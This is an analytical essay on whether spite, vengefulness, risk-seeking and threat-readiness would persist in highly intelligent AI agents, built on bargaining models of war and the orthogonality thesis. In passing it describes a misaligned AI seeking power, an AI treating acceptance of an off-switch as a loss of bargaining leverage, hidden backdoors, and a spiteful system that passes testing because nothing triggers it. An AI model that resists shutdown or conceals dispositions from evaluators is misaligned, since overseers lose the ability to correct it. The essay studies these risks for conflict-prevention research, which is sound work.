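# Whether spite, vengefulness and readiness to carry out threats are independent of intelligence

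## Why smarter agents are expected to avoid war, and what the argument leaves out

Spite, vengefulness, a taste for risk and readiness to carry out threats can all make negotiations fail. A spiteful agent wants another agent to fail and will give something up to see it happen. A vengeful agent wants this for those it believes have wronged it. An agent with a taste for risk prefers a gamble to receiving the gamble's average value for certain. An agent ready to carry out threats will do so even after a threat has failed and carrying it out would only leave the agent worse off. People show all of these traits to some degree, but whether agents much more intelligent than people would show them too is an open question.

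Companies are building AI systems that act on their users' behalf, and some researchers expect later systems to bargain with each other over very large stakes. Work done now on preventing conflict between AI systems is largely wasted if high intelligence is enough to make agents settle their disputes, but it may matter a good deal if intelligence produces spite, vengefulness and readiness to carry out threats, or leaves them unchanged. The expectation that intelligent agents will settle comes mostly from rational choice theory, and it is hard to judge without knowing a few of that theory's terms.

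### Some terms

Economists describe a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility. Utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Someone might be offered a choice between $40 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. If every dollar counts the same to her, the toss is worth $50 and she takes it. If the second $50 would mean much less to her than the first, she may well take the $40, and economists then call her risk-averse. Both choices can be rational, because rationality in this sense means pursuing one's wants consistently, whatever they are.

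A final preference is for something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental preference is for something it wants as a means to something else, as a person may want money in order to travel. Better information often changes instrumental preferences. For example, someone saving for a trip stops when they learn that their employer will pay for it. Whether better information or reasoning changes final preferences is much less clear.

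An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. One situation can have several equilibria. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right.

A misaligned AI is a system whose goals conflict with those of people. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives the early example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft trained to be sociable but that soon began posting racist and sexist tweets. Systems that plan are a larger worry. Developers do not write a goal into such a system; it picks one up in training, and that goal may differ from the one they intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, so a misaligned system would have an instrumental reason to want both. People want them too, so if this is right, disputes are easy to foresee,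 though they would not necessarily end in fighting.

### The puzzle of war

Most disputes do not end in fighting, because fighting destroys things. Two states that go to war over a province will eventually reach some division of it, and both would have been better off agreeing to that division without the casualties. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated this waste as the central puzzle about war and expressed it in a simple mathematical model.

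Suppose two players must either agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so it is worth an average of $50 minus $20, or $30, to each. A player who cares only about the average amount of money should refuse any share below $30 and prefer any share above $30 to fighting. Any division that gives each player between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting would.

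More generally, suppose the thing in dispute is worth 1. Let *p* be the probability that side A would win it in a war, and let *a* and *b* be the value that fighting would destroy for A and B, in the same units. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A therefore prefers a settlement to war if A gets more than *p* − *a*, and B prefers one if A gets less than *p* + *b*. The settlements between those two points form the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total value the war would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Risk aversion widens the range further, since a settlement is certain and a war is a gamble.

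The result requires that there be a true probability of victory, that the parties not be risk-seeking, and that the prize be divisible. Fearon also sets aside leaders who blunder into war, and leaders who collect the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. That leaves the hard case, in which rational parties fight even though there is a range of settlements that both would prefer to war.

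### Why rational parties might still fight

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) applied this analysis to advanced AI systems. Their list of causes, which they believe is complete, includes the two that Fearon found most convincing (private information and the inability to commit) and adds miscoordination and preferences for conflict itself.

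Private information can hide the bargaining range. If both players in the $100 game are sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both $80. Following the economist John Harsanyi, Fearon argues that rational agents with the same information will put the same probability on an event, so such a disagreement has to come from something only one side knows, such as a new weapon or the public's tolerance for a long war. Honest talk would remove the disagreement, but a weak side gains by claiming to be strong, because it gets a larger share if the other side believes it. Each side therefore discounts what it hears, and a side that is strong may have no way of showing it without running a real risk of war.

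Fearon also mentions that, because war is complicated, two groups of analysts with the same facts may reach different forecasts. He classes this as limited rationality and leaves it out of his account, but more intelligence ought to reduce it directly. Goldstein is less hopeful about disputes between AI systems and people. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice benchmark into odds of victory, there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence with quite different tools.

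Two sides can go to war even when neither is misinformed, because they cannot commit to keeping an agreement. Goldstein describes a two-round dispute in which one side expects to be much stronger by the second round. Whatever that side promises now, it will be able to renegotiate later on better terms. The other side can see this and may prefer to fight while its odds are still good. A similar problem makes compromise hard to design when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. For example, an AI system that accepts an off-switch as part of a compromise weakens its position in every later negotiation.

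Fearon accepts that prizes that cannot be split could in principle also cause war, but he doubts that they matter much in practice, since side payments and lotteries can divide almost anything. He reports that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But a lottery only works if something makes the loser accept the result, and Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are better seen as a commitment problem than as a separate cause of war.

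Enemies can fail to coordinate even when neither has secrets or breaks promises. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which two enemies each choose between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4. If both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If they choose differently, the one that chose limited war gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching the other's choice, so limited war by both and total war by both are equilibria. Both sides prefer the first, but each has to guess what the other will do. People often coordinate by settling on a conspicuous limit, such as a coast or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein points out that an AI system may have no territory and no civilians, which would leave fewer such limits to settle on.

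Commitment can itself cause a worse form of miscoordination. In the $100 example, if one player visibly binds itself to reject anything under $65, the other must choose between $35 and a fight worth $30, and it should take the $35. Both players can see the advantage of committing first. If both bind themselves before learning what the other has done, their demands add up to $130 and they fight, although neither wanted to. The ability to make binding commitments, which removes one cause of war, therefore contributes to another. For this reason, Clifton and colleagues hold that commitment and disclosure cannot remove miscoordination on their own.

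### What greater ability could fix

The case for optimism about the first two causes is that AI systems are software, so they can be copied and the copies tested, which is impossible with human diplomats. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also runs a podcast, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and his host Rob Wiblin discussed what such differences might allow. One party could run a copy of the other's negotiating system, see which bargains it accepts, and expect identical copies to behave in the same way. Or the two parties could put their AI delegates in a sealed box where they can tell each other everything, and let out only an agreed deal or a report that there is none. That arrangement addresses the reason for secrecy, because a rival cannot exploit outside the box what it learned inside.

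Transparency would also make promises more credible. The standard example of a commitment problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. A treaty under which each cooperates only if the other does would solve the problem, provided that each could check that the other had adopted it. Dafoe treats building such mechanisms as a hard research problem and does not assume that AI will solve it.

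The most ambitious proposal is to replace the two parties with one. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they spend money on haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each withholds information from the other. If they merge, they spend more on keeping the people inside the merged firm working towards its aims. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for two AI systems, which could create a third system to act for both. Returning to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he judged it likely that AI systems will coordinate more easily than people can, and on a larger scale.

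*Values handshakes*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives an often-repeated illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves as a single successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The successor can use each resource for whatever it suits best, which two separate owners could achieve only by trading. Once the original AIs are gone, neither can break the agreement. Dafoe credits another researcher, Carl Shulman, with a more cautious version, in which the two systems build a third from the ground up so that each can verify that it contains no hidden bias. Only then do they hand over power.

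Dafoe calls the strongest form of this optimism the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could substitute for human labour across most of the economy. The hypothesis is that AI systems get better at cooperating as their general ability grows, until AGI can solve even global coordination problems. Dafoe thinks the hypothesis matters because, if it is true, people could concentrate on making AI safe and leave the prevention of conflict to the AI.

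He does not take it for granted. People share a biology and much of a culture, and democracies can read each other's newspapers, whereas two AI systems might have goals alien to each other. A party to a negotiation has little reason to let its rival read its internal workings. Even full access could mislead, because a developer might hide a backdoor, a small trigger that reverses the system's behaviour and is very hard to find. The forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* adds that future systems may have no explicit utility functions to merge, and compares reading another system's code to two people studying each other's brain scans. Clifton and colleagues worry about computational limits on proof and disclosure, and about an early period in which AI systems can fight but cannot yet safely make such treaties.

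These are serious doubts about how soon and how well the remedies will work, but they do not show that the remedies are impossible. Someone who expects very intelligent agents could reasonably reply that engineering obstacles are the kind that such agents would overcome.

### What the remedies take as given

If that reply is right, two AI systems that can read each other without error, sign any treaty and build any successor will find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, if one exists. The remedies help the parties reach a settlement within the bargaining range, but they don't create the range. Fearon's proof that the range exists depends on both sides seeing the costs of war as losses, and he briefly notes that states might instead enjoy fighting for its own sake. He also rules out leaders who would rather gamble on all or nothing than take an equal share, because few such leaders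 have held power, with Hitler as a possible exception. These assumptions are reasonable for governments but less safe for minds that nobody has built yet. An agent with conflict-seeking preferences, such as spite or a taste for risk, may prefer few settlements to fighting, or none, and perfect transparency would only let the other side learn this accurately.

The super-cooperative hypothesis, even if true, is about agents' ability to cooperate. Dafoe himself distinguishes skill at cooperating from niceness, and says his research programme is about skill. He grants that current chatbots are nice, but says that they deal mostly with individual users, and that a person who sends an AI to negotiate will want it to represent them faithfully rather than be generous. Clifton and colleagues likewise describe the aim of such research as better cooperation between agents whose preferences stay fixed,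 and they list preventing spite as a separate task.

The optimist must therefore also claim that highly intelligent agents would not be spiteful or vengeful, or ready to carry out threats that have failed. Intelligence might remove these traits, for example because vengefulness depends on beliefs about blame that do not survive scrutiny. It might instead leave them intact, as suggested by the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Or it might create them, since an agent known to carry out its threats can extract more from a negotiation, and a clever agent might see the advantage of becoming one. The answer may well differ from trait to trait.

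## What the four traits are, and how they make a bargain fail

Whether intelligence removes a trait depends on what the trait consists of, and everyday words like "spiteful" and "vengeful" cover several things. A manager who dismisses a dishonest employee may want to see him suffer, may want to warn the other staff, or may be following a company rule without much thought. The dismissal looks the same in each case, but if it turned out that the other staff would never hear of it, only the manager who wanted to warn them would have a reason to reconsider.

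### Spite and sadism

Spite here means a final preference, held at least under some conditions, for frustrating what another agent wants. The definition follows *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems. A generally spiteful agent wants to frustrate others whoever they are. A vengeful agent wants to harm those it believes have wronged it or broken a norm. An agent with group-specific spite wants to harm the members of some group, whatever they have done individually. Macé and colleagues consider general spite rare in people and a wish to punish wrongdoers ubiquitous. They place hostility to outgroups somewhere between the two, and think it played a large part in historical genocides.

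A spiteful preference may be active only "under some conditions". Someone who is friendly to everybody until she is cheated, and then wants the cheat to suffer for its own sake, has a spiteful preference even in the years when nobody cheats her. An AI system could likewise behave well through a long period of testing because nothing in the tests triggered its spite.

Psychologists tend to define spite as involving some loss to the spiteful person. Medical Xpress (2014), a science news site, reported on a test of spitefulness developed by the psychologist Marcus and his colleagues. It said that ordinary aggression may carry little risk for the aggressor, while a spiteful act leaves the person who commits it worse off. One of its examples was a finding that drivers take longer to leave a parking space when they see someone waiting for it. Such a loss is useful evidence of spite, since a person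 who gives something up to hurt someone probably wants the hurt itself. It isn't conclusive, because a spiteful person can sometimes do harm without losing anything, and a firm may sell at a loss to bankrupt a competitor when all it wants is the competitor's customers.

A preference can be final whatever its origin. Macé and colleagues suggest that training might favour spiteful agents because other agents give way to them. An agent with this history would simply want its rivals to fail, without calculating that spite benefits it, much as people want sugar without thinking about calories.

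Spite also differs from indifference, although both can lead to terrible treatment of others. The forum post *What is malevolence?* covers both by defining malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or to fail to value it. The distinction matters for bargaining because indifferent agents can still have reason to settle. In Fearon's model of war, neither side cares what happens to the other, yet there is a range of settlements that both prefer to fighting. An indifferent agent will take whatever it can get, but it does not mind if its rival also does well from the deal.

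*Understanding Sadism* (Buhler 2025) defines sadism, a closely related trait, as an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering in a given context. A sadist need not enjoy the suffering. Someone who thinks it fair for a criminal to suffer, and wants it to happen, also counts. Much behaviour that looks sadistic doesn't fit this definition. For example, a crowd at a bullfight may lack sympathy for the bull and enjoy an impressive performance without wanting the bull to be in pain. Buhler criticises some psychologists' questionnaires on the same grounds, because they include statements such as "Watching a fist-fight excites me".

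In a second post, *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (2025), Buhler distinguishes sadism from spite by what the agent wants. A sadist wants the victim to feel something, so it has no reason to target a plant or a voice assistant that it believes feels nothing, and it may be content to hurt someone who consents. A spiteful agent wants a preference to go unsatisfied, whether or not anyone feels bad about it. The two often occur together, as when someone eats meat in front of a vegetarian to enjoy the vegetarian's distress. The difference matters for AI systems because nobody knows whether they can suffer. Two systems that feel nothing could still be spiteful towards each other if each has goals the other can frustrate.

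### Vengefulness and instrumental punishment

Most punishment is hard to interpret because it can serve a purpose and satisfy a grudge at the same time. A punitive disposition is a tendency to punish, whatever the motive. Instrumental punishment is harm that an agent does to a wrongdoer only because it expects this to change the behaviour of the wrongdoer or of others who hear about it. Taylor (2024), in *Measurement Research Agenda*, treats telling the two apart as a separate research problem, since developers may well want AI systems to enforce norms and deter cheats, but would not want them to punish heavily for its own sake.

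A good first test is whether the agent still punishes when the encounter is anonymous, final and unobserved. Suppose one AI system buys a dataset from another and receives junk. It can now spend $10 to wipe $50 from the seller's account. Neither knows who the other is, they will never deal again, and nobody else will learn what happened, so punishing can't improve the seller's treatment of this buyer or affect anyone's reputation. A buyer that punishes only for the consequences will keep its $10, while a vengeful one may well spend it. People in laboratory games often do pay to punish in such situations, as Macé and colleagues note.

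A buyer that spends $10 in secret and $25 when other sellers are watching seems to have both a vengeful motive and an instrumental one, and the extra $15 roughly measures the instrumental motive. A buyer that spends nothing in secret might still be mildly vengeful but think the price too high, so an experimenter should also vary the price.

This test is not quite conclusive. The buyer has to believe that the encounter is secret and final, because a system that suspects hidden observers has a reason to punish to impress them. Even a buyer that believes this might punish without wanting the seller harmed. It may have learned to penalise every bad delivery in an environment where doing so always benefited it, and never learned to make exceptions. Or it may have announced a penalty in advance and be the kind of agent that does what it announced.

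Two further questions help with these cases. The first is whether the buyer would welcome the seller losing $50 in an unrelated accident. A vengeful buyer would, but a buyer that is only keeping its word gains nothing from the accident. The second is whether the buyer looks for a new method when the usual penalty stops hurting the seller. Taylor attributes a preference to a system only if, in a wide range of contexts, including unfamiliar ones, it chooses the actions it believes will bring about the preferred result. A buyer that punishes only out of habit would keep imposing the usual penalty even after it stopped hurting.

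### Risk-seeking and threat-readiness

Fearon points out that risk-seeking only makes sense relative to some measure, such as money or territory. He compares a leader who is risk-seeking about territory to a compulsive gambler who keeps betting until he loses the state.

The phrase "taste for risk" can mislead, because an agent can be risk-seeking about resources without liking risk. For example, an AI system's only goal might be a project that needs 70 per cent of a disputed supply of computing power. Half of the supply would be useless to it, so it would rather gamble on getting the whole supply than settle for half. Its attitude to risk follows from its goal, and a cleverer system with the same goal would gamble too, unless it could find a way to do the project with less. An agent that takes the same gamble because it overestimates its chance of winning isn't risk-seeking in the strict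 sense, and accurate information would correct its mistake.

Threat-readiness is the disposition to carry out threats that have failed. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy a factory unless the owner pays, and the owner refuses. Destroying the factory now earns the blackmailer nothing, so most of the reason for the threat is gone, but a threat-ready blackmailer destroys it anyway. Threat-readiness differs from willingness to make threats, since a bluffer makes them freely but never carries them out.

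### Four sources of the same behaviour

All of these traits are easier to judge with a list of their possible causes. Suppose four buyers behave exactly like the one that wipes $50 from the seller's account in a secret, final encounter.

The first has a final preference that the seller lose. The second is hostile because it believes the seller sent junk on purpose, and it would drop its hostility if it learned that a network fault had corrupted the file. The third acts on the policy it would have chosen before the sale, when the prospect of a penalty might have kept the seller honest. It doesn't weigh each act by its future consequences. The fourth acts out of habit.

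Greater intelligence would affect the four buyers differently. It would help the first find cheaper and less detectable ways to hurt sellers, but whether it would also remove the desire to hurt them is a separate question. The second would get better at telling fraud from accident, so it would punish fewer innocent sellers. It would still punish guilty ones unless intelligence also undermined its belief that guilt deserves suffering. The third would examine its policy and might either abandon it or conclude that it was sound. A clever agent without such a policy might even adopt one. The fourth would have the best chance of improving, because its habit serves none of its goals and it would have a reason to stop once it noticed the waste.

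General spite belongs with the first buyer by definition. Vengefulness mixes the first and the second, because the vengeful agent wants harm for its own sake, but only for those it believes to be guilty. Risk-seeking usually reflects what an agent wants and how much of it the agent needs. Threat-readiness is most naturally a way of deciding, though a vengeful agent or one acting from habit could also carry out its failed threats. This scheme is somewhat too neat for real systems. Taylor doubts that powerful AI systems will be best described as pursuing goals, and if they aren't, the line between a preference and a habit may be blurred.

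### How spite narrows the bargaining range

The worked examples from here on, including the spiteful version of a published model, are this report's own and build on Fearon's account of war.

As in Fearon's model, the prize is worth 1 and A would win a war with probability *p*. War now costs the two sides c_A and c_B. If they settle, A gets a share *x* and B gets 1 − *x*. Each side values an outcome at what it gets minus *s* times what the other side gets, where *s* measures its spite. An agent with *s* = 0.5 would give up to 50 cents to deprive the other of a dollar. Fearon's parties don't care what the other side gets, so they have *s* = 0.

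A settlement is then worth x − s_A(1 − x) to A. In a war A gets p − c_A on average and B gets 1 − p − c_B, so to A the war is worth p − c_A − s_A(1 − p − c_B). A prefers the settlement if it is worth more than the war, which works out as

x > p − (c_A − s_A c_B) / (1 + s_A).

The same steps for B give

x < p + (c_B − s_B c_A) / (1 + s_B).

The bargaining range lies between these two limits, and subtracting one from the other gives its width:

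(c_A + c_B)(1 − s_A s_B) / ((1 + s_A)(1 + s_B)).

Without spite this reduces to c_A + c_B, which is Fearon's result. Spite changes A's limit in two places, and Macé and colleagues describe both effects in words. In the numerator, A's satisfaction at the destruction B suffers partly offsets A's own cost. In the denominator, each unit of the prize that moves from B to A is worth 1 + s_A to A, because A values both its own gain and B's loss, so the costs of war weigh less against what is at stake.

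If both costs are 0.1 and the odds are even, the limits are as follows.

| Spite of A | Spite of B | Least that A accepts | Most that B lets A have | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.467 | 0.600 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

A spiteful A holds out for more, so B may have to give it a better deal. That is one reason competition might favour spite.

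An agent with *s* = 1 cares only about its lead over the other. It may feel no ill will and might instead care a lot about status, which Macé and colleagues list as another motive that could make conflict more likely. Between two such agents, whatever pleases one displeases the other by the same amount, so no deal can be better for both than a war that harms them equally.

Beyond that point, both sides can gain from a more destructive war. Suppose that both have *s* = 2 and that each will lose 0.1 more in the war than they had expected. Each then gains 0.2 from the other's loss, which outweighs their own. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, call a conflict costly if there is some outcome that all the parties would prefer to it, and they warn that a conflict which is costly to people might not be costly to the AI systems fighting it. In this sense,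 the war would not be costly to two agents with this much spite. Better negotiators could not help them, because they want the destruction that a settlement would avoid.

### Why a narrow range makes war more likely

Perfectly informed agents can still settle when the range is narrow but not empty, but real parties are rarely so well informed. If A puts its chance of victory at 60 per cent and B puts A's chance at 50 per cent, A's lower limit rises by 0.1 while B's upper limit stays the same, so the range shrinks by 0.1. The width of the range is therefore also the most the two sides can disagree about A's chance of victory and still settle. With costs of 0.1 each and no spite, they can differ by up to 20 percentage points. If one side has *s* = 0.5, the limit is about 13 points, and if both do, it is fewer than 7.

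If Harsanyi is right, agents with the same information should not disagree about the odds. But private information can also cause war when both sides agree about them. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes the difficulty as a trade-off between risk and return. The more one side offers, the more likely the other is to accept, but the less the first side keeps. Its best offer usually carries some risk of refusal, because an offer generous enough to satisfy every possible opponent would concede too much to most of them.

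*Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, lecture notes from Florida State University's mathematics department, gives a numerical model of this trade-off. One nation takes some of another's territory, and the other either accepts the loss or declares war. Both know each side's chance of winning, and neither is spiteful, but the first doesn't know how costly the second would find a war and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the first nation has a 40 per cent chance of winning and a war would cost it 0.1, its best choice is to take enough territory that the probability of war is 45 per cent. If war would cost it 0.5, it takes less, and the probability falls to 25 per cent. Averaged over all possible chances of winning and costs for the first nation, the probability of war is about 21 per cent. It rises to about 34 per cent if each side's chance of winning is also private.

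The first nation takes bigger risks when it has less to lose, and spite reduces what it feels it has to lose. If it has *s* = 0.5 and everything else stays the same, including its own cost of 0.1, the amount that suits it best leads to war 56 per cent of the time instead of 45. The second nation has not changed. In many of the additional wars, there was a settlement that both nations would have preferred, but the first was more willing to risk missing it.

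Vengefulness works in the same way, except that *s* depends on what has happened. Suppose that two ordinary agents have a range of 0.2 until A comes to believe that B has cheated it. A's spite rises from 0 to 0.5, and the range narrows to 0.133. B thinks the accusation is false and A's new demands are outrageous, and if B is vengeful too, the range falls to 0.067. An explanation might still help, because A's hostility depends on a belief that B may be able to correct. If B really did cheat, the outcome depends on whether A forgives. A forgiving agent's spite falls back once it has received an apology or compensation, and the old range returns. An unforgiving agent's spite stays the same whatever B does afterwards, so every later negotiation between them starts from the narrower range. Pure spite and unforgivingness are both conflict-seeking preferences, since both shrink the set of settlements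 that an agent prefers to conflict. However, a careful opponent can avoid provoking an unforgiving agent, whereas pure spite doesn't depend on provocation.

Threat-readiness falls outside this group. In the example without spite, an A that has threatened war unless it gets 0.55 still prefers any share above 0.4 to fighting. If B believes the threat, it gives way and keeps 0.45, which is better than the 0.4 it would get from war. If B thinks the threat is a bluff and offers 0.5, an ordinary A would accept, but a threat-ready A fights and both end up worse off. The bargaining range was there throughout, but A's disposition ruled out most of it and left no way to recover from a misunderstanding. Transparency helps much more here than with spite, because B would have given way if it had known that A was serious. It helps less if both sides have made such threats and their demands add up to more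 than the whole prize.

### Risk-seeking, and a lottery that beats war

Risk-seeking narrows the range of fixed settlements that both sides prefer to war, and can eliminate it, even when neither side cares how the other fares. The Florida State notes show this by setting each side's utility equal to its share of the prize raised to some power. A power below 1 makes a side risk-averse, 1 makes it neutral, and above 1 makes it risk-seeking. In their example, one side has a 40 per cent chance of winning and war costs each side 0.2 in utility. If both are neutral, they can agree on giving that side anything from 0.2 to 0.6 of the prize. If both have a power of 1.5, the range is only about 0.34 to 0.46. If both have a power of 2, there is no share that both prefer to war.

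That is less final than the case of two very spiteful agents. Suppose that each side has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the prize and leave the winner with the remaining 0.8 and the loser with nothing. Suppose also that each side's utility is the square of its share. Winning is then worth 0.64, so an even chance of winning is worth 0.32. To be as well off with a fixed share, each side would need the square root of 0.32, or about 0.57. Together they would need about 1.13, but there is only 1 to divide.

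The two sides could instead toss a coin for the whole prize. Each would have an even chance of getting everything, which is worth 0.5, and both prefer that to a war worth 0.32. The coin toss is worth more because it is the same kind of gamble as the war but leaves the prize undamaged. Either side would accept any lottery that gave it more than a 32 per cent chance of winning, so they have a wide range of odds to bargain over.

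The example fits Powell's general claim that, as long as fighting is costly, there are agreements all sides prefer to it, even when the sides are risk-seeking. The obstacle, he argues, is that they can't commit to keeping such agreements. The coin toss has this weakness because, once the coin has landed, the loser gets nothing by honouring the result and a gamble worth 0.32 by going to war. The winner can foresee this, so neither side has much reason to toss the coin unless something binds them both to the outcome. Two AI systems could solve this problem if they could hand the prize to a mechanism they both trusted, or build a joint successor to carry out the result, but people mostly can't do either, at least when the prize is a country.

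### Losing a trait and avoiding its costs

If the two risk-seekers learn to use lotteries, they stop fighting, but they are as risk-seeking as before. Each still values half the prize only a quarter as much as the whole and would still refuse an even split. Intelligence has ended the conflict without changing their preferences, so evidence that intelligent agents will not fight over a prize isn't evidence that they will not be risk-seeking.

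How much intelligence can help without changing the agent depends on the trait. Lotteries don't help the spiteful agents in the earlier example, because they value an even chance of the whole exactly as much as half of it. If only one side is spiteful, there is usually a range of deals both would accept, and skilled negotiators will find it more often than clumsy ones. A vengeful agent may accept a fine, which gives it money as well as the wrongdoer's loss, and does much less damage than a feud. Two threat-ready agents that can read each other's intentions may go for years without a threat failing, in which case their readiness does them no harm. Two agents spiteful enough to welcome the damage have nothing to negotiate, and only a change in what they want would bring peace.

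The distinction also matters after a settlement, because a trait that does no harm today can do harm when circumstances change. Suppose that A, with *s* = 0.5, has long been at peace with an equally strong B, and that B then becomes weak. A would now have a 95 per cent chance of winning a war and would lose only 0.02 from the fighting, while B would lose 0.3 from the fighting as well as any share of the prize it gave up. B offers to surrender the whole prize, which is worth 1 to A. The war is worth 0.93 to A in expected gains and another 0.125 in satisfaction at what B suffers, so A refuses. Without the spite, A would have accepted any share above 0.93.

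## The argument that any level of intelligence can go with spite

The spiteful A that turned down B's complete surrender made no mistake in its reasoning, and a cleverer A with the same preferences would have made the same choice. The main argument that intelligence need not remove spite generalises from cases like this one.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its usual name. His orthogonality thesis compares intelligence and final goals to the two axes of a graph, on which a possible agent can sit at more or less any point. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on an island, and another only wants to make paperclips. Neither is spiteful, but the argument carries over to spite in four steps:

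1. Intelligence is skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are.
2. A preference for another agent's loss is a consistent goal.
3. The skill needed to reach that goal is the same skill that serves other goals.
4. A highly intelligent agent could therefore be spiteful.

The third step is easy to accept. To frustrate B, an agent has to work out what B wants, predict what B will do and find a way to interfere. An agent that wanted to help B would need the same knowledge, and could use it to harm B if its preferences were reversed.

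Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The first exception probably applies to spite, since a system needs enough intelligence to have some idea of what another agent wants before it can want the opposite.

### Building a spiteful agent

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong describes ways an intelligent agent with almost any goal could come to exist. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent that would be better than any other at collecting whatever reward it was offered, up to a finite constant. The design works for any reward, so it would work for one that rose whenever B lost something. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations, but Armstrong imagines asking such an agent to design the best practical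 agent with the same goal. If it could succeed, a practical agent with that goal is possible too.

Anyone who thinks that an efficient agent with a particular goal can't exist has to accept surprising consequences. A whole society that spent a million years and vast resources trying to build one would inevitably fail. No pattern of rewards could train such an agent, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one.

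Evolution has already produced vengeful agents of human intelligence. Armstrong thinks the ethics of great scientists varied about as much as other people's, and he mentions Isaac Newton as a vindictive example. He argues that if developers can build human-level AI at all, they can build one with any goal that some human has had. They could also exaggerate human vengefulness to make what he calls an anti-agent, whose only goal is to thwart one particular agent. It might keep ruining an enemy's country after the enemy had died, because the enemy would have hated to see it.

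Armstrong extends the argument beyond human ability by supposing that developers could build an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A vengeful agent of ordinary ability could ask the oracle which action would hurt its enemy most, and then do it. Together they would form a highly intelligent and vengeful system. Someone who thinks no such system is possible must explain why nobody could build the oracle, even though any superintelligent AI would have to predict the consequences of its own actions.

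Some of Armstrong's constructions produce spiteful behaviour without clearly producing spite. In one, a simple program threatens to erase the rest of an AI unless that part pursues a given goal. If the goal were to harm B, the threatened part would harm B only to survive, and would stop if the threat ended. Armstrong suggests that a humanlike part would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors.

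He also distinguishes two ways the orthogonality thesis could fail for superintelligent AI. One, which he calls convergence, is that every such system people designed would end up with one of a small set of goals. He finds this very unlikely, partly because designers who saw it coming would do everything they could to prevent it. The other, incompleteness, is that no such system could have goals from certain large categories, and he concedes that his arguments against this are weaker. Incompleteness would be enough for an optimist about spite if spite were in one of those categories. But people are already vengeful, so the optimist would have to explain why a goal that is possible at human intelligence becomes impossible above it.

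### Whether two agents can spite each other consistently

The second step, that spite is a consistent goal, looks obvious when only one agent is spiteful. It is less obvious when both are. Each then wants the other to be worse off by the other's own standards, which include the other's spite. Let x_A and x_B be what A and B get before spite is taken into account, and let each agent's utility fall by *s* times the other's utility:

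U_A = x_A − s U_B

U_B = x_B − s U_A

Putting the second equation into the first gives U_A = x_A − s x_B + s² U_A, and therefore

U_A = (x_A − s x_B) / (1 − s²).

If A gets $60, B gets $40 and *s* is 0.5, A's utility is about 53.3 and B's is about 13.3. These values are consistent, since 60 minus half of 13.3 is 53.3, and 40 minus half of 53.3 is 13.3.

At *s* = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the original equations would require U_A and U_B to add up to both 60 and 40, which is impossible. If A and B got equal amounts, the equations would have infinitely many solutions, so they still wouldn't determine U_A and U_B. This seems to show that two agents cannot both be very spiteful.

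Most of the difficulty comes from the way the equations are written. As long as *s* is less than 1, dividing by 1 − s² changes the scale of A's utility but not the order in which A ranks outcomes, so A makes the same choices as an agent whose utility is x_A − s x_B. This is the kind of spite that narrowed the bargaining range in the earlier examples. The simpler formula still works when *s* is 1 or more.

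The equations fail because each agent's satisfaction depends on the other's. A's gain annoys B, B's annoyance pleases A, A's pleasure annoys B again, and so on. When *s* is below 1, each round has a smaller effect than the one before, so the total converges. At *s* = 1 the effects never shrink. Above 1 the equations have a solution again, but it no longer describes spite. With *s* = 2, for example, A's utility is (2x_B − x_A)/3, so A would want less for itself and more for B.

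The argument has a limit in the extreme case where two anti-agents, A and B, each want only to thwart the other. A wants the opposite of whatever B wants, and B wants the opposite of whatever A wants, so neither has a preference about anything else. Armstrong points out that an agent can pursue even a logically impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic, but these two agents have no definite goal to pursue.

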